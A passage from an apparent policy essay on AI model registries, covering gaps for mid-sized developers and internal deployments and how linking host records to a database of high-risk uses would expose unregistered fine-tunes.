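Mid-sized developers would remain hard to deal with under this scheme. A company with $50 million in revenue could release a 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP model that is unusually good at designing pathogens, and the only record of it would be on the host's site. McKernon and colleagues' lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on data from dangerous fields would cover some of these cases, if the developer was honest about the data. Organisations that use a downloaded model internally for something that isn't on the high-risk list would also be hard to reach. A factory that asks Heron to schedule boiler maintenance, for example, might hear of the flaw through a voluntary mailing list or a general warning, or not at all.

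Linked records would also make missing entries easier to spot. The outsiders who compared the data broker registers had only company names to match. With a shared field for the base model, a journalist could compare a host's records with the database of high-risk uses. If the host listed forty Heron fine-tunes for ranking job applicants and the database contained only one recruitment tool built on Heron, she could ask the other thirty-nine uploaders about the gap. Some would be students who never sold anything, and the others would need to explain why their tools weren't in the database.
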